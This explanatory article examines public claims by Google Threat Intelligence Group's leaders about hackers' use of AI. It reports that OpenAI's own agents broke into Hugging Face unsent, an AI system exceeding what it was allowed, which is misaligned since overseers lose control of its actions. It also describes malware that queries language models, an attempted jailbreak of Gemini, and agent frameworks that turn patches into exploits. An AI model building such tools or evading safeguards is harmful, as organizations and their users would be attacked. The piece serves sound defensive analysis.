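# Sandra Joyce, John Hultquist and Shane Huntley of Google Threat Intelligence Group on AI and cyberattacks

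## The group, its three public voices and their evidence

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) is the part of Google that tracks and reports on hacking groups, to protect Google and to inform its customers and the public. Sandra Joyce leads the group, John Hultquist is its chief analyst and Shane Huntley is its chief technology officer. Since 2025 GTIG has published a series of reports on how hackers use artificial intelligence (AI), and the three discuss this work at conferences, in articles and with the press. Their statements are relevant to three disputed questions: what AI adds to a cyberattack, how far AI systems now carry out attacks themselves, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from the technology.

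Threat intelligence is the work of finding out who carries out cyberattacks, what they want and how they operate, so that defenders know what to prepare for. Threat actors are people or groups that carry out or attempt cyberattacks, whether criminal or working for a state. Analysts usually start without a culprit's name. When they notice the same servers, habits and malicious software (malware) in several break-ins, they attribute the break-ins to one group and give it a provisional label until they learn more. Government-backed hacking groups are often called APTs, short for advanced persistent threats.

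Many attacks begin with phishing, messages that trick people into giving up a password or opening malware. Others exploit flaws in software. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a patch, an update that repairs the flaw.

### How the group came about

GTIG combines two older teams. Google's Threat Analysis Group (TAG) defended Google and its users against government-backed attackers, serious criminals and information operations, which are coordinated attempts to deceive and influence people online. Mandiant, a company Kevin Mandia founded in 2004, investigated break-ins for customers and gathered intelligence on the attackers. Google completed its $5.4 billion purchase of Mandiant in September 2022, according to CRN's *Kevin Mandia Stepping Down As CEO At Google-Owned Mandiant*. The two teams kept their own identities at first, and Google's *Fog of War*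 (2023), a joint study of cyberattacks around the war in Ukraine, still listed TAG and Mandiant as separate authors.

Mandia stepped down as Mandiant's chief executive at the end of May 2024, before the merger. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Joyce, who ran threat intelligence, and Jurgen Kutscher, who ran Mandiant's consulting arm, would then report directly to Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud. Google seems never to have announced the founding of GTIG. It was using the name by October 28, 2024, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Hybrid Russian Espionage and Influence Campaign Aims to Compromise Ukrainian Military Recruits* (2024) explained in a parenthesis that the group consisted of TAG and Mandiant.

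A note at the end of Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes GTIG as a union of TAG and Mandiant Intelligence that aims at "eliminating entire classes of cyber threats" against Google's parent company Alphabet, its users and its customers. Google used nearly the same words in material on protecting Canadian elections. By this description, GTIG took in Mandiant's intelligence analysts, while the consultants who go into a victim's network after a break-in remained a separate team that works closely with it. In July 2026, with Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026), Google began replacing Mandiant's and TAG's separate labels for hacking groups with a single set of two-word names. The Iranian group APT42, for example, became CALANQUE ION.

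### Joyce, Hultquist and Huntley

Joyce is Vice President of Google Threat Intelligence. Google Cloud's *Sandra Joyce* credits her with 27 years of intelligence experience. Crane NXT's *Sandra Joyce* says she worked directly with government agencies while at Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organization, from 2003 to 2015. She then held leadership posts at FireEye, which became Mandiant. She is also a retired US Air Force Reserve officer and teaches at the National Intelligence University.

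In public, Joyce mostly addresses people who run security for large organizations. Her RSA Conference speaker page, *Sandra Joyce*, lists a presentation on March 23, 2026, at the conference, one of the industry's main yearly gatherings. She also writes for *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a Google newsletter for chief information security officers, the executives responsible for a company's security. Her article there, *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, explained GTIG's November 2025 findings. Many of her readers decide what their companies buy, which matters when she moves from describing a threat to recommending a response.

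Of the three, Hultquist is the one news readers are most likely to come across. He was involved in counterinsurgency operations in the US Army and later held senior intelligence analysis positions, according to MIT Technology Review's *John Hultquist*, a biography from his years at FireEye. He then led the cyber espionage practice at iSIGHT Partners, an intelligence company that FireEye bought. SecureWorld's *John Hultquist* credits his team there with uncovering Sandworm, a Russian hacking group. He founded two security conferences, CYBERWARCON and SLEUTHCON, and teaches at Johns Hopkins University. Google Cloud's *John Hultquist* lists him as chief analyst at GTIG, though its heading still uses the older label "Mandiant Intelligence".

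Hultquist usually tells reporters what a new GTIG report means. He did so in September 2026 for Woollacott (2026), whose article *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* appeared in the trade publication IT Pro the day after GTIG's report. He and Joyce divide the work only loosely, however. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Hultquist (2026) presented the February 2026 report to the same executives Joyce writes for.

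Huntley comes from the Google side of the merger. Before joining Google in 2010, he was a technical director in the Australian government, working on what *Shane Huntley*, from the Taiwanese security conference CYBERSEC, calls "Network Exploitation Technology". He co-founded TAG and later directed it, when it tracked more than 270 government-backed groups. By 2026 he was chief technology officer and senior director of Google's threat intelligence organization, the title he held as a CYBERSEC speaker. He speaks mainly on technology and on threats in Asia and the Pacific. An earlier biography, OffensiveCon's *Shane Huntley*, describes his team's work as "fundamental to separating reality from hype" about government-backed attacks, a fair standard for judging all three speakers.

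All three still held these posts as of their most recent public biographies and press appearances, in 2026. Their careers have been in intelligence and security, and none of the biographies mentions a background in building AI models. Their views should therefore carry the most weight on who attacks whom and how, and less on how quickly AI models will improve, which any forecast about AI-driven attacks partly depends on.

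### The AI Threat Tracker

Most of what the three say about AI goes back to one series of reports, GTIG's AI Threat Tracker. It grew out of *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, whose release on January 29, 2025 SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025) covered the same day. The forerunner and the issues since then are:

- January 29, 2025: *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (forerunner)
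- November 5, 2025: *Advances in Threat Actor Usage of AI Tools*
- February 12, 2026: *Distillation, Experimentation, and (Continued) Integration of AI for Adversarial Use*
- May 11, 2026: *Adversaries Leverage AI for Vulnerability Exploitation, Augmented Operations, and Initial Access*
- September 8, 2026: *From Prompting to Autonomy*
- November 16, 2026: *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*

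In these titles, a prompt is the text that a user types into an AI system. Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another to copy its abilities. "Agentic" refers to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to results.

The scope of the series has widened. The forerunner covered only government-backed groups' use of the web version of Gemini, Google's AI model. The September and November 2026 issues cover Gemini and tools from outside Google. When a later issue contains something that an earlier one lacked, attackers may have changed what they do, or GTIG may have looked in more places. Often both will be true. The titles grow more dramatic from one year to the next, but readers cannot tell from the titles alone which explanation applies.

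### Where the evidence comes from

In its May 2026 issue, Google Threat Intelligence Group said its findings came from Mandiant's responses to break-ins, Gemini, and its own research. Each source shows a different part of an attack.

GTIG can read the prompts that attackers send to Gemini. For the January 2025 report, it started with threat actors it already knew, used technical signals to connect them with activity on Google's platforms, and then examined their prompts. Human analysts reviewed some of the prompts, and a language model helped with the rest. Starting from the user matters because the prompts can look innocent. Google said that requests from Chinese government-backed groups resembled those of an IT administrator trying to save time. Only the identity of the person asking made them suspicious, so this evidence is only as reliable as GTIG's identification of the account.

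If Google has identified the attacker correctly, the prompts show unusually directly what the attacker intended, and they also show whether the model helped. In one case, a government-backed group pasted in a publicly available jailbreak, a text meant to get a model past its safety training, and asked for a program to overwhelm websites with traffic. Gemini refused, and the group abandoned the session. The prompts cannot show whether an answer Gemini did give was used in a real attack, or what the same group asked another company's model.

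Mandiant's investigations start with a victim, who calls in its consultants after a break-in to reconstruct what the intruder did. Google Cloud said this work took more than 450,000 hours in 2024. For example, *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes malware that let spies keep long-term access to American organizations. It draws on intrusions that Mandiant had handled since March 2025, at law firms and software providers among others. Of the three sources, these investigations provide the best evidence of actual harm. They provide weaker evidence of AI's role, because malware works the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. To identify that role, investigators need some further trace, such as instructions to an AI system that the attacker left behind.

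GTIG's evidence also includes years of tracking attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026) describes a campaign by UNC2814, a suspected Chinese espionage group that GTIG had tracked since 2017. The campaign had targeted telecommunications companies and government bodies in dozens of countries. GTIG, Mandiant and their partners disrupted it in February 2026. A disruption is action against an attacker's accounts, servers or tools, rather than only protecting the target.

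Long records of this kind matter to the debate about AI because nobody can say that AI has given a group a new ability without knowing what the group could do before. Tracking also reveals operations that no customer has reported. The Russian campaign that GTIG described in October 2024 used a persona on Telegram that offered free software to potential Ukrainian conscripts and delivered malware.

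GTIG's evidence also benefits from Google's size. *Google Threat Intelligence*, a Google Cloud sales page, lists 4 billion protected devices, 1.5 billion email accounts and 100 million blocked phishing attempts a day. Few organizations can match that, although GTIG acknowledges that no two organizations see exactly the same threats. Its findings should be strongest when several sources support them, for instance when a group that GTIG has followed for years asks Gemini for a tool and Mandiant later finds that tool in a victim's network. Outsiders usually cannot check whether this has happened, because GTIG publishes its conclusions and selected details but not the prompts or the victims' records.

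### Four kinds of statement

Joyce, Hultquist and Huntley use this evidence to make several kinds of statement, often within one interview. They report observed cases, make assessments of the general situation that go beyond those cases, forecast what will happen, and recommend what defenders should do. The example of an observed case below comes from the September 2026 tracker, as CyberInsider reported it. The recommendation comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the November tracker.

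| Kind of statement | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Observed case | A criminal actor used several AI agents to build and launch a large theft of login details in under six hours. | Records of the incident that contradict the account |
| Assessment | All threat actors now use AI in some capacity. | Active groups that do without it |
| Forecast | Threats will evolve in step with attackers' adoption of new AI technologies. | Later events |
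| Recommendation | Organizations should counter automated attacks with nonstop, AI-based defense. | Defenders who follow the advice and fare no better |

The assessment in the table is the one in the headline of Woollacott's article. The original wording was more careful: "we can assume" that all threat actors use AI. This is an inference from the threat actors GTIG can see, probably a sound one, rather than a finding, since nobody has observed all of them. The forecast, from the January 2025 report, is so general that almost nothing could refute it.

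GTIG's wording is a fairly good guide to whether a statement is an observation, a judgment or a forecast. In the January 2025 report, its analysts "observed" cases, judged a development "unlikely", and "anticipated" what would come. Press headlines tend to drop these words. Some publications consist largely of forecasts, such as the yearly outlook in which Google (2026) collected its leaders' views on security in 2027.

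The group's recommendations call for the most caution, because Google sells security products. "Google Threat Intelligence" is the name of both the organization Joyce leads and a paid service that Google Cloud launched in May 2024 as part of a range that includes Mandiant's consulting. The AI Threat Tracker's web pages have an invitation above the text to request a demonstration of that service. Google Threat Intelligence Group went further in the November 2026 announcement, presenting the shift to autonomous attacks together with Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini to defend against them.

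Google can gain by making the threat look large, but it also sells Gemini, so it has a reason to show that attackers get little out of Gemini. The January 2025 report described at length requests that Gemini had refused. Neither interest makes an observed case false, but both affect which cases Google publishes and how readily it advises defenders to use something it sells.

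## What AI adds to an attack

People who say that AI is changing cyberattacks may mean that attackers use AI, that it makes their existing work cheaper or better, or that it lets them do things they could not do before. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence.

Hackers' use of AI is the easiest thing to establish. A single prompt from a known hacking group is enough, and so is malware that contains instructions to a model. Showing that AI improves their work requires a comparison, such as how long the same task takes with and without it. Google has made such comparisons among its own staff, and Joyce reported in April 2025 that Gemini helped them write summaries of security incidents 51% faster and that the summaries did better in blind reviews. GTIG cannot run a trial like that on hackers, so it has to judge from what they ask AI for and what they do afterwards.

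Showing that AI gave an attacker a new ability is harder still. Analysts need a record of what the attacker could do before, and a reason to think that AI made the difference rather than practice or a new recruit. It also matters who the ability is new to. A beginner may produce working malware for the first time with a chatbot's help, but defenders have dealt with such malware for decades. A kind of attack that nobody had ever carried out would be a far bigger change.

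### From productivity tool to working malware

Joyce argued against exaggeration in her keynote at the RSA Conference in April 2025. In the version she published on April 30, she wrote that much of the public discussion could feel "overly alarmist". Attackers used Gemini as many other people do, to brainstorm and refine their work. She wrote that AI was making the existing phases of an attack more efficient and that GTIG had seen no fundamentally new attacks.

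Her evidence was GTIG's January 2025 report. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the research for it took place during 2024. Google had found that government-backed groups from more than 20 countries used Gemini, with Iranian and Chinese groups using it most. More than ten of the groups were Iranian and only three were Russian. *Google's Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn't unlocked new attacks* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that more than 20 were Chinese.

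These figures show that attackers used AI, but the examples in the report suggest that the benefit was often small. One North Korean group asked repeatedly for code to record from a webcam and received several versions, none of which seemed to satisfy it. Questions about South Korean nuclear plants produced answers that an ordinary web search would have found. DRAGONBRIDGE, a pro-China influence operation, had been using AI-generated news presenters in its videos since 2022, but Google saw no significant rise in engagement from real viewers.

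GTIG concluded that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". For skilled hackers, it compared AI to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two widely used toolkits for breaking into systems. GTIG said AI could also help less skilled hackers learn and build tools more quickly, and might let them do some things they couldn't do before. It found no sign of capabilities that no hacker had before.

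By November 2025 Joyce's account had changed. Joyce wrote that threat actors were "moving beyond using AI solely for productivity gains" and were experimenting with a new type of malware in live operations. Malware normally carries its own instructions, but the new programs sent requests to an AI model while running and acted on the answers.

In the report behind her article, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five malware families with new AI features. It had seen three in operations and called the other two experimental. One of the experimental programs, PROMPTFLUX, requested new code from Gemini to help it evade antivirus software. Its developer had not yet enabled the function that would let it rewrite itself, and the group judged that the program could not compromise a victim's device or network.

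PROMPTSTEAL is stronger evidence, because attackers used it on real targets. In June 2025 GTIG found the Russian government-backed group APT28 using it against Ukraine. The program was disguised as an image generator, but in the background it queried an AI model for commands to collect information about the computer and copy documents, then ran whatever came back. GTIG had never before seen malware query a language model in a live operation. Still, the theft was of a familiar kind, and a competent programmer could have written similar commands into the program in advance. GTIG gave no indication that APT28 stole more this way than it would have with conventional malware.

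Two less striking cases in the same report are better evidence of new abilities. A suspected Chinese group used Gemini to help it work with cloud systems and other technology it did not know well. TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian group that had relied on publicly available tools, began developing its own malware and used Gemini for the research. GTIG described this as an evolution in the group's capability. Other groups could already do all of this, and TEMP.Zagros might have managed it without AI, but later. Its use of Gemini also helped Google disrupt the campaign, because the group pasted in a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key.

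Joyce also wrote that a maturing underground market for AI tools had made it easier for less sophisticated criminals to get started. GTIG follows this market through advertisements and discussions on criminal forums. These are good evidence of what sellers offer, but weak evidence that unskilled buyers succeed with the tools.

Google was inconsistent about how much had changed. Its paper *AI risk and resilience* described the malware of late 2025 as "potentially newer classes of threats" that were exponentially harder to detect, while an earlier report by Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) had called the technique "nascent". In February 2026, GTIG again wrote mainly about productivity gains, this time in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. The programs Joyce described in November look like early exceptions to that pattern.

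### The zero-day of May 2026

*Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, April 28, 2026) reported Joyce's view that attackers were using AI for scale, speed and sophistication. More scale and speed would improve what attackers already do, while sophistication could mean new abilities. Two weeks later, GTIG published the case that comes closest to showing a new ability.

On May 11, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) announced that it had found a zero-day exploit in a threat actor's hands that it believed AI had produced, the first it had seen. The exploit was a script that GTIG found while analyzing the tools of several prominent criminal groups, which had planned a mass attack together using the flaw. The flaw was in a popular open-source program for managing computer systems through a web browser. The script let its user get around two-factor authentication, the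 extra check that follows a password, but the attackers would still have needed working login details for each target.

GTIG relied on the script itself as evidence, because it does not believe the attackers used Gemini and so had no prompts to examine. The code was full of explanatory comments like those in teaching material, had detailed help menus and followed a textbook style. It also scored the flaw on the industry's standard severity scale, and GTIG attributed that score to a model making things up. From these signs, GTIG had "high confidence" that the attackers had used an AI model to help find the flaw and turn it into a usable exploit.

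That judgment covers both finding the flaw and writing the script, and the evidence is stronger for the second. Comments, menus and an invented score are good signs that a model wrote the script, but they reveal little about who found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. GTIG's argument that AI found the flaw depends on the type of flaw. The program's developer had built in an exception that contradicted the program's own security rule. Conventional testing tools tend to miss such errors because they mainly look for crashes and mishandled input, whereas leading language models are increasingly able to compare what a developer intended with what the code does. AI could therefore plausibly have found the flaw, but so could a person, since people find errors of logic too.

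GTIG worked with the program's maker to disclose the flaw responsibly, which normally gives the maker time to prepare a patch before the details become public. The mass attack may never have started, so nobody can say how much damage the exploit would have done. In its announcement for general readers, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google claimed only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack.

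Attackers were already using zero-days before this case. GTIG counted 75 exploited in 2024, according to the newsletter that carried Joyce's keynote. AI may have given the criminals an ability they had lacked, but GTIG did not name the groups or the program, or say whether the groups had found zero-days before. The case is therefore strong evidence that criminals use AI to build exploits, but only suggestive evidence that they could not have done so without it.

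In the same report, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. GTIG judged that the resulting collection of exploits would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance". A skilled person can do each of these checks, but perhaps no group of ordinary size can do all of them, and an improvement that large is hard to distinguish from a new ability.

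### Whether Hultquist and Huntley disagree

Hultquist said of the zero-day that the AI vulnerability race, the contest to find software flaws with AI, had "already begun". Huntley sounded calmer in an interview with Fortune India the same month, where he said that AI strengthens existing threats and creates no entirely new ones. *AI is industrialising cybercrime* (Jain, 2026), a summary of a Times Now piece published two weeks after GTIG's report, quotes him as saying that AI lets both attackers and defenders "operate faster and at greater scale". He added that AI was accelerating an existing trend, because ransomware and other cybercrime had already become efficient and industrialized.

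The two statements are compatible. Hultquist said attackers had already started using AI to find flaws, while Huntley was discussing whether AI produces new kinds of threat. A criminal who finds a zero-day with AI confirms what Hultquist said and also fits Huntley's description, since criminals exploited zero-days long before they had AI. Woollacott reported that by September Hultquist was warning of "a scaled, faster adversary", which is very close to Huntley's wording. Huntley's view is harder to reconcile with Google's own phrase about newer classes of threats, although Google qualified it with "potentially".

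Events since May mostly fit Huntley's description. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* (2026), an account of GTIG's November report, attackers use language models to compare a program's code before and after an update, which can reveal the flaw that the update repairs. Hackers made such comparisons by hand for years, but AI makes them quicker, so organizations have less time to install the update.

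Huntley's claim is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an old threat can become much worse without being "entirely new." Nor does the claim settle what happens when people gain the ability to carry out familiar attacks that were previously beyond them. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) presents GTIG's September 2026 findings in those terms. Its main example is TeamPCP, the criminal group it identifies as responsible for the six-hour theft of login details. GTIG's point about TeamPCP concerned scale, meaning how many targets a small group can attack. A group can match a state's reach in that sense without matching its skill or patience, but the distinction may not matter much to the victims of a mass theft.

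### "All threat actors"

Hultquist went furthest in September 2026. Woollacott reported him as saying that all threat actors can be assumed to use AI "in some capacity" and that "their operations have benefited".

The part about use is probably close to the truth, partly because "in some capacity" would include a group that has only translated one email with a chatbot. It is still an assumption rather than a count, but it is a sensible rule for planning, since a company that prepares for attackers with AI loses little if one of them does not use it.

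The part of Hultquist's claim about benefit is weaker. Some operations clearly have benefited, but GTIG's reports also include the influence campaign whose AI presenters attracted no extra viewers and the Iranian group that revealed its server. In May 2026, GTIG still found that AI had given influence campaigns no breakthrough capabilities. Hultquist may have meant that attackers benefit on balance, which is likely, but GTIG has not measured this.

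Even if AI helps every attacker, it may not be what makes the worst attacks succeed. In Computer Weekly's *Google: Don't get distracted by AI, focus on real cyber threats*, Luke McNamara, GTIG's deputy chief analyst, argues that many of the most damaging breaches still rely on old methods. He urges security chiefs to concentrate on the methods hackers use now.

### Attackers GTIG cannot see

All of these judgments depend on what GTIG can observe, and capable attackers have good reasons to avoid Google's models. GTIG acknowledged this in its first report, where it wrote that it had found little use of Gemini by Russian government hackers in 2024 and that the reasons were unclear. The hackers might have avoided Western platforms to escape monitoring, used Russian AI tools, run models on their own computers, or preferred another Western model.

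In June 2025, GTIG caught the Russian group APT28 using PROMPTSTEAL, malware that queried Qwen, a Chinese model, through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The group was using AI in live operations, and a search of Gemini's records would have missed it. The zero-day of May 2026 apparently involved no Google model either. Both cases, among GTIG's most important, were discovered because the attackers left traces in their code, and attackers who left fewer traces would have been harder to catch.

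Other AI companies see some of what Google misses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in which attackers tried to use its model, Claude. Some activity may be invisible to every AI company. GTIG suspects that UNC6508, a Chinese-linked espionage group, installed a freely downloadable model inside cloud systems it had already broken into. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* explains that the model ran on the victim's computing resources and sent no requests to an outside service.

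Attackers have also become better at hiding who they are when they do use commercial models. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described relay services that pool many accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models, and tools that open new accounts automatically. This weakens the method behind the January 2025 report, which relied on linking prompts to hackers GTIG already knew.

The gaps probably bias GTIG's picture toward careless attackers and those who do not mind using an American company's product. GTIG saw no new capabilities in 2024, but this is good evidence only about the groups it watched using Gemini, and poor evidence about the most careful groups. That is no reason to assume the careful groups have made a breakthrough. A breakthrough that mattered would eventually have to be used against a victim, and Mandiant or another investigator might then find it, though perhaps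 long afterward and with little left to indicate that AI was involved.

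## Speed and AI agents: the forecasts and what followed

In autumn 2025 GTIG published a forecast about AI agents in *AI-Powered Adversaries Require AI-Driven Defenses*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief for readers interested in national security. GTIG expected attackers to begin using AI "imminently" to find unknown software flaws and to automate break-ins. At the time it saw only "scant signs" of either.

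### How GTIG reasoned

The forecast about break-ins started from what GTIG had seen in Gemini's records. Chinese espionage groups already inside a victim's network sometimes asked Gemini how to carry out the next step. One group asked how to install a Microsoft Outlook add-on without anyone noticing. Gemini gave advice, but a person still had to read it and act on it.

GTIG argued that an agent could take over that part too. The agent would get the advice, act on it and continue through the network until it achieved the intruder's aim. Defenders were already building such agents, and criminals had discussed at least one related open-source project. Agents would make attacks more numerous, because several could replace each person, and faster, because they could react quickly to a new flaw or a brief gap in a victim's defenses.

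Google's AI agent Big Sleep had found more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and GTIG argued that a similar agent could find them for an attacker. States already spend heavily on zero-days, and GTIG expected the problem to grow significantly unless defenders used AI to find the flaws first.

This reasoning is weakest where it moves from AI that gives advice to AI that acts. An experienced intruder can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may act on one, fail and alert the victim. The forecast therefore depended on how reliable agents would become, which GTIG did not discuss.

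GTIG also predicted what it would be able to see. It thought attackers were unlikely to use mainstream public models for this work, and it expected the most sophisticated groups to move quickly but be the hardest to observe. This made the forecast hard to refute, because a year without evidence would also have fit it. A good deal of evidence did appear, some of it involving mainstream models.

### From experiments to the six-hour campaign

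In February 2026 Hultquist said in The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding* that North Korean and Iranian hackers had adopted AI early to deceive people, while Chinese groups were developing various uses for agents. GTIG's report that month described a Chinese group that invented a scenario and asked Gemini to test ways around the defenses of specific American targets. This was preparation for an attack, and Hultquist said only that groups were developing uses for agents.

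GTIG's later evidence on Chinese groups is similar. In September, according to SecurityWeek, GTIG had seen one group experimenting with AI tools to build an automated system for breaking into networks and working inside them. In November, GTIG described a China-linked group that was building an attack framework, probably for espionage. These groups may have progressed slowly, or they may have used their agents where GTIG could not see them.

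Joyce told Mitchell in April 2026 that intruders used to pause for days or weeks while they researched the next step or looked for help, and that some now asked AI instead. She said GTIG had also seen attackers use HexStrike MCP, a tool made for red teams, who attack organizations with permission to test their security. Fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet widely seen, but Joyce said, "I think we're going to see it very, very soon."

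GTIG's September report described an attack of the kind Joyce had forecast. It took place in the second quarter of 2026, around the time of her interview or within two months of it. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* that the attackers first compromised a cloud resource, then planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. SecurityWeek quoted GTIG as saying that they used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents.

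Six hours is quick for a job that includes building the means of attack, but neither article compares it with the time the same group would have needed without AI, so the time saved is unknown. People chose the aim and started the process. Hultquist's warning that month of "a scaled, faster adversary" fits the case well, because the attackers stole something ordinary but did it quickly and to many victims.

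GTIG described the case as an incremental shift rather than a sudden jump to autonomous attacks. Mitchell reported that GTIG had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems to exploit zero-days against real targets.

### The November case

GTIG's language changed quickly in the following weeks. On October 30, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offered advice on "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". On November 16, GTIG announced a critical inflection point. Its main evidence was a server that attackers had left exposed on the internet.

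The server held a framework that GTIG called exploit_agent. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the framework connected several agents to leading AI models and to others that ran locally. The agents watched widely used web software for patches. When a patch appeared, they compared the old code with the new to find the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it against targets that might not have installed the patch yet, all without needing human approval.

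The same server held data stolen from victims and scripts for exploring a network, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which let an intruder control a web server from outside. One script removed webshells that rival hackers had installed. The operator seems to have been interested mainly in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the code were in Russian, but GTIG did not name a group or a state. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that one comment was an instruction to the user to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat". That reads like a chatbot's note to the person it was helping, so AI may also have written part of the framework.

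Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at GTIG and one of the report's authors, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that this was the first example GTIG had identified of a threat actor using language models to automate finding a flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get into organizations. Her description ends with the break-in, so it is narrower than Otto's, which has no human in the loop at any stage of the intrusion. The scripts on the server were for later steps, but neither article establishes whether an agent or a person ran them.

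The difference matters because the 2025 forecast was largely about what an agent would do once it was inside a network. The exploit_agent case is good evidence that attackers have automated getting in, but much weaker evidence that they have automated what they do once inside. It is also unclear how well the framework worked. Matthews (2026) notes in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organizations the operator had successfully attacked with it. The stolen data proves that there were victims, but the operator could have reached some of them with the other tools on the server.

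It is also unclear whether the November evidence contradicts what GTIG wrote in September. Riley reported that GTIG had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines in September and that this had since changed. According to Mitchell, the September statement covered only zero-days. exploit_agent worked on flaws that already had patches, so the narrower statement could still be true.

GTIG thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on patched flaws than on zero-days. A patch limits how much code the model has to examine, while the search for a zero-day may cover an entire program. If GTIG is right, its 2025 article put too much emphasis on zero-days and too little on the time between a patch's release and its installation.

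Hultquist's comment on the November report fits this better than the headlines did. Matthews quoted him as saying that attackers were mostly still going after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". A flaw with a published patch is known, and it remains unfixed wherever nobody has installed the patch, so his description covers the kind of flaw that exploit_agent looked for.

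The other November cases involved less automation. One attacker used CAIRN, an open-source framework that coordinates several agents, during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Between late August and early October, another used a customized platform built on PentAGI, a similar framework, to scan a wide range of organizations in Asia for flaws. Riley describes both as automating separate steps. Scanning is weak evidence of autonomy because attackers have scanned with ordinary software for decades.

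### What counts as autonomous

Some people call an attack autonomous when AI does nearly all the work, and others only when nobody has to approve the important steps. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on roughly thirty organizations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work while people made four to six key decisions, so the campaign was autonomous only by the first definition.

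Joyce's remark in April 2026, five months later, was accurate despite this campaign, because she was talking about attacks that were fully agentic, on a mass scale and widely seen. In Anthropic's case, people made the key decisions, thirty targets were too few for a mass attack, and a single campaign did not make the practice widespread. However, a listener who had not heard of the campaign could have concluded from her remark that agents were less advanced than they were.

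The Anthropic case supports GTIG's 2025 forecast better than exploit_agent does in one respect, because Claude also did much of the work inside victims' networks. Both cases count against GTIG's expectation that attackers would avoid mainstream models, since one used Claude and the other used outside AI providers alongside local models.

Google's November 2026 statement is harder to interpret. It said that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and described attackers' frameworks as working "all without human involvement". But The Hill's *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (2026) reported that GTIG's analysts put the threat at Stage 5, in which AI models carry out "multiple attack lifecycle stages" with at least one human operator involved.

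Both descriptions can be true if the slogan refers to the agents' repeated work and Stage 5 to the whole operation, including the person who set it up. Somebody had to install exploit_agent, give it access keys and presumably decide that French websites were of interest. After that, the agents could go from one patch to the next without further instructions. Or GTIG may have chosen the stage to represent attacks in general rather than its most automated case. The Hill defines only Stage 5, so its readers cannot tell how far that is from full autonomy.

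By that definition, though, Stage 5 does not seem new. In the campaign Anthropic reported in 2025, AI carried out several stages of an attack with human operators involved, so attackers had arguably reached Stage 5 a year before GTIG announced it. The new element in exploit_agent was that it could go from finding a flaw to attacking a target without needing human approval.

There was a partial precedent for this in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face without any criminal or government having sent them. That incident had already shown that agents could break into a real company's systems without a person directing the attack. GTIG's claim to have found a first still holds, because it is about threat actors.

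Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described exploit_agent more carefully than Google did. In Information Age, he said the attacker had set the system up to turn a newly released patch into "an attempted break-in" without anyone directing it along the way. His description acknowledges that a person set the system up and allows that its attempts may have failed.

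### How much faster

Google reported that the time for the hand-off between the first and second stages of an attack fell from eight hours to 22 seconds, making it about 1,300 times shorter. This figure covers only the hand-off, so it does not mean that whole attacks became 1,300 times faster.

The fall in hand-off times does not show that AI was the cause. Often one criminal group breaks into a network and another takes over to steal data or demand a ransom. If the two groups agree in advance, an ordinary script could install the second group's malware within seconds of the break-in, without any AI. To attribute the fall to AI, Google would need to show that the fast hand-offs involved AI and that the slow ones did not.

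The attacks on PaperCut's print-management software are better evidence. In late August 2026 attackers exploited two flaws in the software as zero-days. After the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits in less than a day. Four days after disclosure, according to Riley, the security company GreyNoise tracked attackers who hit hundreds of organizations and had probably used language models to build their exploits. In one network the intruders gained control of an administrator's account within minutes. An organization that normally takes a week to install patches would have been too late.

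The number of zero-days has also grown, as GTIG forecast. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. However, August is only one month, and the count does not show how attackers found the flaws. Better detection could also have raised the count. The zero-day of May 2026, which GTIG believes criminals found with AI's help, is more direct evidence of AI's role, but SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' errors probably interfered with their use of it.

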